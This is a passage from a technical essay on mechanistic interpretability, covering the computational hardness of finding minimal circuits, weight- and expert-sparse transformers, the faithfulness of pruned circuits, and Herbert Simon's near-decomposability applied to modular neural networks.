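One might hope that better software will find much smaller graphs. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard this is for plain feed-forward networks. One of their problems is to take a network *M*, an input *x* and a limit *u*, and find a set *C* of at most *u* units that produces the same output without the others:

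*C*(*x*) = *M*(*x*)

They proved that this problem is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem without the computing time exploding as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Finding a circuit that matches the network on all inputs is even harder. Restricting the search to shallow networks or small circuits doesn't remove the difficulty. No efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest, under any of the five definitions of "close" that they considered.

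A search that removes units one at a time can end with a larger circuit than necessary. Suppose an output unit turns on when its total input reaches 6, and four units send it 6, 2, 2 and 2. A program removes each unit in turn and puts it back if the output changes. If it starts with the unit that sends 6, the output stays on because the other three still supply enough. Removing any of those three would then turn the output off, so the program ends with a circuit of three units when one would have been enough. Checking all 16 subsets of the four units would avoid this mistake, but a thousand units have about 10³⁰¹ subsets, far too many to check.

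Adolfi and colleagues also found an easier problem that may be good enough, which is to find a circuit that produces the right output and contains at least one unit the circuit is known to need. If all the units are switched off one by one in a fixed order, the output is right at the start and, except in trivial cases, wrong at the end, so at some point switching off a single unit breaks it. A program can find such a point among a million units in about 20 tests by repeatedly halving the stretch where a break must lie. The units still on just before the break form a solution, though many of them may do nothing. The researchers think existing search programs mostly find circuits of this kind, which would explain why their results are often larger than necessary and fail on new inputs.

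These proofs rule out a general, efficient way to confirm that an attribution graph is as small as possible. Researchers can still draw useful graphs, because the pruning program ranks nodes by estimated influence and doesn't try to find the smallest possible set. If pruning leaves 300 nodes, a circuit of 30 might explain the output equally well, and there may be no practical way to find out. The published sizes therefore show how small an explanation current methods can produce, but a smaller one could be adequate.

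The proofs also concern the worst case, and trained networks may have some internal structure that makes the search easier in practice. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but say the evidence so far is against it.

Similar results exist for accounts of the mind. In earlier work on more abstract networks, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, proved that a computational difficulty remains even if researchers overcome many of the other obstacles, and that approximation doesn't avoid it. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* uses a similar proof to challenge the belief that artificial networks offer a shortcut to theories of cognition because researchers can observe and alter every part of them. With a complete log of the agent's hour, researchers would have the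 measurements they need, but searching for an explanation would still be difficult.

### Could AI systems read the graphs?

People may not have to read the graphs themselves. Anthropic suggests that AI might help make sense of longer texts, and Ameisen and colleagues remark that it may one day be enough for AI systems to interpret the features.

This is a good reply as far as the reading itself goes, because thousands of copies of a program could finish a 360,000-hour task that one person could not. In early 2025 Ameisen and colleagues found labels written by people more reliable than automated ones, but AI systems have improved a great deal since then. People also mislabel features. Looking only at sample texts, the researchers mistook a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 for a feature for sums that end in 5. They noticed the mistake by checking the feature on every pair of two-digit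 numbers, but nobody can check a feature about refusing requests on every possible request.

Speed helps much less with the search for the smallest circuit. Each added unit doubles the number of subsets to check, so a program that runs a million times faster can search only about 20 more units in the same time.

The AI system also has to report its findings to the people who asked, and giving them the whole graph would not help. If it instead gives them a sentence such as "the agent changed course because three tests failed", they can check it without reading the graph, by deleting those results from the text and seeing whether the agent still changes course. One such check would not rule out that the AI system left out something important. Still, checking a short claim is far easier than finding it, so AI readers could help a lot if a short and accurate description exists.

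That such an explanation exists is a separate assumption, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The principle is that when a neural network generalises, meaning it does well on cases it was not trained on, people can understand the structure of the algorithm it uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present this as a conjecture and argue that attempts to explain networks by their internal mechanisms can't succeed unless it is true.

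There is some reason to believe this, because a network can't handle new cases by memorising old ones. It has to exploit regularities, and people can often describe those. Haiku, for example, adds 36 and 59 by working out the approximate size of the sum along one path and the last digit along another, then combining them into 95. Nobody programmed this method, and it differs from the one taught in school, but it takes only a sentence to describe.

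However, addition is an unusually orderly task. A network might handle a less orderly one with thousands of rules of thumb that each apply in a few situations and can't be summarised briefly. It would still generalise if new cases were similar enough to old ones. Lindsey and colleagues describe massive complexity as their most consistent finding, even for simple texts. We can't tell from their success rate of one in four whether the model works this way, because the failures may come from the model or from limits of the tool, such as frozen attention.

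The principle also leaves open how long an understandable description may be. Even if every one of the 18 million activations in the agent's hour had a clear label, the list would be too long to use. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, object that explaining an AI system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole, which people need to know to judge whether it is safe. They recommend studying its mechanisms instead. Attribution graphs describe mechanisms, but each covers a single token, so researchers would still need to join them together before the graphs could meet this objection.

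## How much does it help to remove most of the connections?

Attribution graphs get large partly because most units in a language model affect most units in later layers. Researchers have to estimate all of these effects before discarding the small ones. They could instead train a network with few connections. If each unit receives signals from only a handful of others, researchers may be able to trace an output back to its causes by hand, as in the dog, cat and milk example.

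### Three kinds of sparsity

A network is sparse if most of its parts are zero or switched off. With weight sparsity, most connections are exactly zero for every input. With activation sparsity, the connections exist, but few units are active at once. With expert sparsity, the network contains separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them to run on each token.

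Suppose 1,000 units send signals to 1,000 others. The table shows how many connections exist and how many can affect the result for one token.

| Kind of network | Connections that exist | Connections in use for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Activation sparsity, 20 senders active | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Expert sparsity, 1 of 10 blocks running | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
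| Weight sparsity, 1 weight in 1,000 non-zero | 1,000 | at most 1,000 |

Activation sparsity makes single units easier to interpret, at least in small models. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 units, and for each token all but the eight most active are set to zero. The researchers had another language model describe 100 of the units from sample texts, then use each description to guess which new texts would activate the unit. It guessed correctly 87% of the time, compared with 61% for units in a dense model that predicts text equally well and 50% for random guessing. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 units were enough to preserve 95% of the model's probability for "eat". The median in further examples was 12, though these counts exclude the attention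 heads.

Many of the largest language models already use expert sparsity because it saves computation. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested how well the activation of a single unit indicates whether a token belongs to a given category, using 12 models and 58 categories. Units inside experts did better than units in dense models, and the advantage was larger in models that run a smaller share of their experts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) had found the same trend in much smaller networks. The comparison by Herbst and colleagues somewhat favours experts, because they tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

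In both designs, an active unit can still have thousands of connections. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post about the study described next, gives this as the reason for choosing weight sparsity. Weight sparsity guarantees that few units interact, but training this way takes a great deal of compute.

### Training with one weight in a thousand

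Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models at OpenAI for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and lowered the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. They also limited activations so that about one in four is non-zero. The models learned from Python code written by other language models, and most could read only 256 tokens at a time.

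The researchers then wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose a single next token from two options. In one task, the model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python uses `.add` to extend a set and `+=` to extend a string.

To find the circuit for a task, a program learns an on/off switch for every node so as to minimise

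average loss on the task + *c* × number of nodes left on

The loss on one prediction is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right token, and *c* sets how much weight the program gives to keeping circuits small. Any node that is off stays at its average activation over the training text. The researchers usually aimed for a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token. They counted nodes very finely, so a single unit that reads one number from the residual stream and writes one number back counts as three nodes and two edges.

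On average across the tasks, the circuits in a weight-sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss, which means the two predicted code equally well in general. Switching off only the nodes in the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model depends on them. Widening a model while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller.

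### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Given `print("hello`, for example, the model has to predict whether `")` or `')` comes next.

The opening bracket and quotation mark form one token, either `("` or `('`. Two units in the first feed-forward layer respond to it. One, the quote detector, is positive for both kinds of quotation mark. The other, the quote type classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Both write their results to the residual stream.

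An attention head in a later layer uses these results. For each token, an attention head computes a key, which helps to determine how much to take from that token, and a value, which is what it takes. In this circuit, the key comes from the quote detector and the value from the type classifier. The current token supplies a third number, the query, which here is always about the same positive number. Leaving out a scaling constant, the share of attention that token *j* receives is

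share of *j* = e^(query × key of *j*) / (sum over all tokens *i* of e^(query × key of *i*))

Suppose the query is 1, and the key is 6 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The quotation mark then receives e⁶ / (e⁶ + 20) = 0.95 of the attention. If its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single mark, and the other tokens' values are 0, the head outputs 0.95 for a double mark and −0.95 for a single mark. A positive output raises the probability of `")`, and a negative output raises the probability of `')`.

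This is a complete unit-level account of a choice made by a trained language model, and it is about as easy to follow as the network of dog, cat and milk. It has only twelve nodes, so a computer could test all 4,096 subsets of them in moments.

The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its four main components to the rest of the network. The other 32 may do something else on other texts. Gao and colleagues looked at the nodes across the whole training text and found that only some had the same meaning everywhere.

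### Counting brackets

Closing a list in Python is a harder task. A flat list such as `[1, 2, 3` needs one closing bracket, and a nested list such as `[[1, 2, 3` needs two.

The circuit starts with a number that is high at every open bracket. An attention head in an early layer gives every token about the same share of attention, so its output is the average of this number over all the text so far:

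depth signal = number of open brackets / number of tokens

A second attention head promotes `]]` only if the depth signal is above a threshold. This works if the texts are of similar length, but the circuit should fail in two situations, illustrated here with made-up numbers and a threshold of 0.1.

| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Depth signal | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 15 | 0.067 | `]` (right) |
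| Nested list | 2 | 15 | 0.133 | `]]` (right) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray open bracket | 2 | 15 | 0.133 | `]]` (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 30 | 0.067 | `]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues tested both predictions on the full model, with no nodes switched off. A stray bracket in a comment did make the model close a flat list with two brackets. On long nested lists, it predicted one bracket instead of two, and these mistakes closely tracked the decline in the depth signal. The researchers call this context dilution. The string circuit should be less vulnerable because it depends only on the sign of the signal. With 255 other tokens instead of 20, the output in the example above would fall from 0.95 to 0.61 but stay positive.

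Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, although the researchers had found this weakness by studying a sparse model and hadn't traced the dense models' circuits. The dense models may average over the text in the same way, but other mechanisms could also get worse with length, so the shared failure does not show that the circuits match.

The dilution result shows that an account based on single units and weights can correctly predict how behaviour changes as a text gets longer. But the texts are short. At the 50 tokens per second assumed earlier for the agent repairing a program, 256 tokens would take about five seconds.

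### The price of a small circuit

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar ability. This is partly because today's chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the non-zero weights in a sparse model are scattered. The researchers expect improvements, but they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They also struggled to keep circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their 2026 review.

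Studying the circuits also takes human effort. The researchers studied them in detail for only three of the 20 tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. This work included removing unnecessary nodes by hand and changing activations to test their descriptions.

The descriptions also get less complete as the tasks get harder. The simplified bracket circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the channels it uses have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers also left out 11 attention channels and 48 feed-forward units, which have another 1,217 edges. They thought this circuit would be difficult to trace without already knowing which task to look at.

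The researchers are confident only of the outline of how the model does the third task, which concerns variables. When the code says `current = set()`, one attention head copies the name `current` onto the token for the set. When the name appears again later, a second head uses the name to find that token and copies back the fact that the variable is a set. This is a small example of a model using its record of earlier text as a memory. The attention channels involved have 100 edges to the rest of the network.

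### Does the circuit describe the whole model?

A small circuit that gives the right answers may not show how the full model gets them. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories. Weight-sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and results on the third were mixed.

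Drori then tried the pruning program on a nonsense task. The normal task was to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The program still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for similar performance on the normal task. Switching off most of a network changes the signals that the remaining nodes receive, so a program choosing among thousands of nodes may find a combination that solves a task the full model never performs.

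Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The examples used for pruning always had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender, and the full model got 81% of those sentences right. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits got nearly all the same-gender sentences wrong, so they followed a rule that the full model could not have been using.

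Drori set inactive nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which may give more faithful circuits. Drori estimates that using averages would have required about 100 nodes even for the simple pronoun task. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test in which inactive nodes take values from other texts. Their predictions about brackets are better supported because Gao and colleagues confirmed them on the full model.

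It also matters whether researchers count weights or nodes. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image-recognition network, then trained it further to recover some of the lost accuracy. The circuits for recognising a particular class of image, such as alligators, then contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, respectively. But they had slightly more nodes, and they had fewer weights only because the whole network did. The same effect could account for part of the factor of 16 in Gao and colleagues' study, since they counted edges. It's unlikely to account for all of it, because Drori counted nodes and still mostly found smaller circuits in the sparse models. Training a network with few connections from the start probably changes how its computation is organised, whereas removing connections afterwards may not.

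### What does a single weight do?

A circuit explains what some of the weights do for one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether they could briefly describe when a given weight matters across all the text a model normally handles.

Researchers set one weight to zero, recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed most, and showed those passages to another language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions. One weight in Gao and colleagues' model, for example, matters when the current token is `import` or `from`.

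To score a description, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the description said it mattered:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

They also calculated the recovery with the weight restored everywhere except the described places, which they call the inverse. A good description has a high recovery and a low inverse, so its score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 and restoring it in the described places leaves an increase of 0.0002, the recovery is 0.8. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0009, the inverse is 0.1. The score is then 0.8, above the researchers' threshold of 0.75. They rejected any description that applied to more than half of all tokens, and they tested the best description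 for each weight on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The percentages depend on which language model writes the descriptions, but their order was the same with all four language models the researchers tried. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models had reliable descriptions.

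Sparsity therefore helps a lot, but 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model still have no reliable short description. Even the successful descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Most depend on a single token, and few involve more than two or three neighbouring tokens. None tracks a condition over a longer stretch of text, such as whether the current token is inside an open string. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their short functions can't easily express such conditions, so some weights may depend on them without the method detecting it. The string circuit suggests another explanation. It tracks an open quotation mark using several parts, each with a simple job, so a description of any one weight would not mention the open string.

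### Making existing models sparser

Applying sparsity to existing models would be more useful, since nobody is likely to train the most capable models this way. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt by training a sparse model alongside a dense one and linking the two with "bridges". Before each attention or feed-forward layer, a bridge translates each model's activations into the other's. Training rewards accurate translation and also rewards matching the dense model's predictions when a run starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other.

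An investigator can then find a meaningful node in the sparse model, change it, and use a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. In a test with four-layer models, the researchers used text with a double quotation mark and set the sparse model's quote type node to its value for a single quotation mark. After translation, this change made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. Changing a node that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect, but in the right direction.

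These results cover only two nodes and one small dense model, and the researchers call them preliminary. The results show that the translated change affects the dense model's choice, but not that the dense model reaches its choice by the same steps as the sparse one.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense model's own weights. They replace a table of weights *W* with the product of two sparse tables:

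*W* ≈ *A* × *B*

The product passes through a set of intermediate units. Each reads from a few inputs, listed in *A*, and writes to a few outputs, listed in *B*. A unit that reads from 5 inputs and writes to 5 outputs represents 25 connections with 10 numbers.

They replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward tables in the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. At first the errors accumulated and the model's loss was 3.90. After they adjusted the non-zero numbers, it fell to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for training from scratch. Its circuits were better on two of four tasks and about equally good on the other two.

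This takes far less compute, but the result is much less sparse. The new tables contain about a third as many non-zero numbers as the originals, whereas in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models only 1 in 1,000 numbers is non-zero. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to a model with 27 billion parameters. It explained the same behaviour with fewer edges than a transcoder, but they replaced only one of the model's tables.

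Others change an existing model so that one behaviour depends on fewer connections. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) repeatedly removes the weakest connections and trains a small set of added weights so that the remaining connections reproduce the original model's output. The program undoes a removal if task accuracy or general text prediction gets too much worse. Across eight models and four tasks, the resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those the strongest published search method found in the unchanged models, though they were larger in 2 of the 32 combinations.

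Nineteen of the circuits were small enough for Senthil Kumar to test every subset of their edges. Eleven had no unnecessary edges, which can't be guaranteed for larger circuits. The model could still contain a smaller circuit elsewhere. Each edge also joins whole attention heads or feed-forward layers, so a circuit with 13 edges could contain thousands of units. Because the additional training changes the model, the circuit may not describe how the original model worked.

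Ordinary models may need less treatment than these methods apply. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the feed-forward units of dense models give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and they trace circuits using those units directly.

### From quotation marks to goals

The string circuit applies to every string of the same kind, whereas an attribution graph explains one token in one text. If the agent repairing a program closes 1,000 strings in an hour, and its model has a circuit like this one, an investigator needs only one explanation for all 1,000 choices of quotation mark. But that explanation would not help answer the original questions about the agent, such as why it edited the wrong file first.

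The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised this problem in a comment on leogao (2025), *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the post that announced the study. He asked how to scale the method to circuits for the high-level goals and principles behind important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. In their paper, Gao and colleagues expect that, even on optimistic assumptions, circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models will be extremely large, and that people may need AI systems to make sense of them. They also allow that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

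They suggest reducing the problem by training a sparse model with bridges on only a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception or the pursuit of goals. A circuit found this way would still describe a single forward pass. For the agent that drops its first idea after twenty minutes, the circuit might show how the model responds to three failed tests once they are in the text. To explain why those tests were there, an investigator would have to look at what the agent did earlier in the hour.

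## When can parts of a network be described separately?

Weight sparsity reduces the number of connections, but where the remaining ones run also matters. Suppose each of 1,000 units has ten connections. If these go to random units, a change in one unit can reach most of the network in about four steps. If nearly all of them stay within groups of 20 units, an investigator can study one group, called a module, at a time. In the early 1960s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon worked out how modules help describe a process that runs for a long time.

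### Rooms and cubicles

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the rooms have almost the same temperature too.

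Simon called a system of this kind nearly decomposable. Its subsystems behave almost independently over short times, and over long times each depends on the others only in aggregate. Tomorrow's temperature in one room depends on the average temperature next door, not on which cubicle there was warm this morning. Once temperatures have evened out within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

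The mathematics comes from Simon and Ando's *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961), which represents a system as a table of how strongly each part affects each other part. If all the large entries fall within separate blocks, the system behaves like a set of independent subsystems plus one small system with a single variable for each subsystem.

To explain an hour of behaviour, an account that follows every unit has to track millions of fast details through thousands of steps. In a nearly decomposable system, it could drop those details once each module had settled and continue with one number per module. Newell's bands, in which longer actions belong to higher levels, fit the same pattern. Simon thought this pattern was very general. For example, small parts of a molecule vibrate faster than the whole, and senior executives generally plan further ahead than their subordinates.

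### Four units in two pairs

Take four units, A1 and A2 in one pair and B1 and B2 in the other. Activity flows from the more active to the less active of any two units, at a rate equal to their coupling times the difference between them. The coupling is 1 within a pair and 0.01 between every unit of one pair and every unit of the other. For A1 this gives

rate of change of A1 = 1 × (A2 − A1) + 0.01 × (B1 − A1) + 0.01 × (B2 − A1)

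The equation for A2 is the same with A1 and A2 exchanged. Subtracting it from the equation for A1 removes B1 and B2 altogether:

rate of change of (A1 − A2) = −2.02 × (A1 − A2)

Averaging the two equations instead removes the flow between A1 and A2. Each pair's average then moves towards the other's at 0.02 times the difference between them, so

rate of change of (average of A − average of B) = −0.04 × (average of A − average of B)

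A difference within a pair therefore halves every 0.34 time units, and the difference between the pairs halves every 17 time units. For example, the four units could start at 8, 4, 3 and 1.

| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 6.19 | 5.66 | 2.21 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 5.78 | 5.77 | 2.23 | 2.22 |
| 25 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| 100 | 4.04 | 4.04 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

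From time 3 onwards, each of the four units is within 0.005 of its pair's average. If time is measured in minutes, differences within a pair disappear in a few minutes, but 9% of the difference between the pairs remains after an hour. The two averages at the start are enough to predict the four values at the end of the hour.

Raising the coupling between the pairs to 1 makes differences within a pair and between the pairs decay at the same rate, 4. At time 1 the units stand at 4.07, 4.00, 3.98 and 3.95, so A1 and A2 differ by 0.07, and the averages of the two pairs also differ by 0.07. At no point has each pair settled while the pairs still differ. Describing the network therefore takes all four numbers as long as any differences remain, and a single number afterwards.

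Between these extremes, the shortcut gets gradually worse as the coupling *c* between the pairs increases. Differences within a pair decay (1 + *c*) / (2*c*) times as fast as the difference between the pairs, which is 50.5 times as fast when *c* is 0.01, 5.5 times when it is 0.1, and 1.5 times when it is 0.5.

### When averages mislead

The example is unusually simple because every unit in one pair has the same links to the other pair. Suppose only A1 and B1 are linked across the pairs, with a coupling of 0.04. Calculating from the averages still gives a decay rate of 0.04 for the difference between the pairs, but the true rate is 0.0392 because A1 is always a little closer in value to the B units than A2 is. After an hour, 9.5% of the difference remains, compared with the 9.1% calculated from the averages. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*,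 worked out how the accuracy of the approximation depends on the strongest coupling between groups. In this small example, the error in the rate grows roughly with the square of the coupling, so it is tiny for weak links but soon becomes serious as they get stronger.

A more basic objection is that the proof assumes linear effects. The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that small initial differences in a non-linear system can become large, which makes it doubtful that one can separate the influences of connected subsystems. Even a single threshold can cause this problem. Suppose that an irreversible change happens if A1 ever exceeds 6. Starting values of 7 and 3 for the A units have the same average as 5 and 5, but only 7 and 3 trigger the change, so a difference that lasted a few seconds affects the rest of the hour.

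Non-linearity doesn't always have this effect. Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, obtained results similar to Simon's for the long-run behaviour of one kind of non-linear economic model. But neural networks contain many thresholds, so the result may not hold for them.

Unlike in the building, activity in one forward pass of a language model goes through each layer once and then stops, so differences within a module have no time to fade. Modules would still shorten the description of the pass. Over the agent's hour, each pass affects later ones only through the token it adds to the text, which carries at most 17 bits of information if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. That is very little information, but the link between passes isn't weak in Simon's sense, because a single "not" can change everything the agent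 does next.

### Looking for clusters in trained networks

Simon expected to find nearly decomposable systems in nature because complex things made of stable parts are the ones that have had time to evolve. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts. Each time they add a part, there is a 1% chance of an interruption that makes the unfinished piece fall apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go and finishes 44 of every million he starts. Hora builds stable pieces of about ten parts each and finishes nine in ten of the pieces he starts. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

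This argument does not apply well to trained networks. Training shifts all the weights a little at a time, and a half-trained network keeps what it has learned when training stops. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a trained network has modules.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, did this for networks that classify images. Their standard network has four hidden layers of 256 units and about 400,000 weights. A program divides the units into 12 clusters so as to keep strong connections inside clusters as far as possible. The score for a division is

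n-cut = sum over all clusters of (strength of connections leaving the cluster ÷ total strength of connections to its units)

A connection's strength is the absolute value of its weight. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives roughly the share of connection strength that crosses cluster borders. In the four-unit example, that share is 0.02 / 1.02, or about 2%.

Some clustering will appear in any network whose weights differ in size. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer, usually 50 times, and clustered the shuffled networks in the same way. The table converts their scores into shares. "Pruned" means that they removed 90% of the weights during further training. Dropout switches off random units during training.

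| Network | Share crossing borders | Share after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 84% | 85% |
| Handwritten digits, pruned | 74% | 77% |
| Handwritten digits, pruned, with dropout | 70% | 77% |
| ResNet-50 (photographs) | 34% | 35% |
| Inception-V3 (photographs) | 24% | 24% |

Every digit network was more clustered than all 50 of its shuffled versions, so training does produce some structure. But even in the best case, 70% of the connection strength crosses cluster borders, far above 2%. In the two large photograph networks, a much smaller share crosses, but the share is almost the same in their shuffled versions. Most of their clustering must therefore come from how engineers laid out the layers, not from training.

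Other experiments suggest that the learned part of the clustering is related to the task. Networks that memorised random labels for 3,000 random images were more clustered than their shuffled versions, but networks that failed to learn such labels were not. Filan and colleagues also placed two digits side by side in one picture. When the network had to add the digits, and so could usefully process each half separately, the share crossing borders in pruned networks was six percentage points lower than in their shuffled versions. When both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it, the share was one point lower.

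If separate regions of a network handled separate kinds of picture, networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines should also have been more clustered than networks trained on either kind alone. Instead, their clustering fell in between. Some convolutional networks, a type designed for images, were less clustered than their shuffled versions.

### Rewarding modularity

The simplest change Filan and colleagues made to training to produce more modular networks affects only the starting weights. They gave each hidden unit one of ten random tags, multiplied the weights between units with different tags by 0.6, and multiplied those between units with the same tag by 4.6. They then trained and pruned as usual. For handwritten digits, the share crossing borders fell from 74% to 48%, with no loss of accuracy. The effect was much smaller for convolutional networks.

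Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, made long connections expensive instead. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every unit a position in space and adds a cost to the training loss that grows with the length of each connection. In a simple version of such a cost,

added cost = *λ* × (sum over all connections of size of weight × length)

The penalty on a weight of 0.5 is then ten times as large over a distance of 2 as over a distance of 0.2. Training moves the computation onto short connections where possible, and on simple tasks the resulting modules are visible in a drawing of the network. Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks lack visible modules because rearranging the units within a layer does not change the usual training loss, so training has no tendency to keep related units together. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*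 (2025) applies the same kind of penalty to networks that learn to make decisions from reward. It also adds methods for extracting the modules, since drawings are of little use for a large network.

Units that lie close together in a drawing may not work together. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) considers whether the penalty distorts the network and makes its circuits harder to find.

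Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, extended the idea to language models. They divide each table of weights into *k* clusters and measure

*C* = sum of squared weights inside clusters ÷ sum of all squared weights

If the weights are unrelated to the *k* clusters, *C* is about 1/*k*. With two clusters, the best division found in an ordinary image network had a *C* of 0.6, only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. Results were similar for Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million weights.

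They then trained networks to minimise the usual loss minus *λ* × *C*. Which units they grouped together at the start didn't matter, so they divided each layer into equal blocks. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition (adding as on a clock face) perfectly while *C* reached 1 throughout, so no weights connected different blocks. They also fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, with four clusters in its feed-forward tables. One or two clusters on their own were enough for most of the model's correct predictions, whereas a model fine-tuned without the *λ* × *C* term often needed three or four.

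The first versions of the paper also reported that clusters specialised in different tasks, such as one in an image network that was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer. In a July 2025 revision, Golechha and colleagues concluded that their clustered models are no more specialised than ordinary ones, although they do have smaller circuits. Some of that reduction may be automatic, because four equal blocks with no connections between them contain only a quarter of the original connections, which leaves fewer for a circuit to include.

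### Experts and weight components

Models with expert sparsity have modules by design, because units in different experts of the same layer have no direct connections. But every expert reads from and writes to the residual stream, so what one expert writes can affect every expert in later layers. The residual stream would therefore need special treatment, as consumption did in Simon's analysis of the economy. Most industries deal mainly with a few others, but consumption has strong links with nearly all of them.

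Another difficulty is the number of routes a token can take, which is 10²⁰ if a model has 20 layers and picks one of ten experts in each. A description such as "this expert handles program code" would shorten the account only if it predicted which tokens the router sends there and what the expert adds. Experts may not divide the work in ways people would recognise. Designers often add a term to the training loss that spreads tokens evenly, and this may split one topic between experts or combine several in one. Golechha and colleagues mention two methods meant to give experts clearer roles. Gradient routing fixes in advance which task each expert will learn, so someone can later remove a single ability. MONET trains experts to take different types of input without anyone assigning the types.

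Because of superposition, it may be a mistake to look for modules among units at all. Two mechanisms can use the same units and still do separate jobs. Parameter decomposition therefore divides the weights into simpler pieces:

*W* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₃ + …

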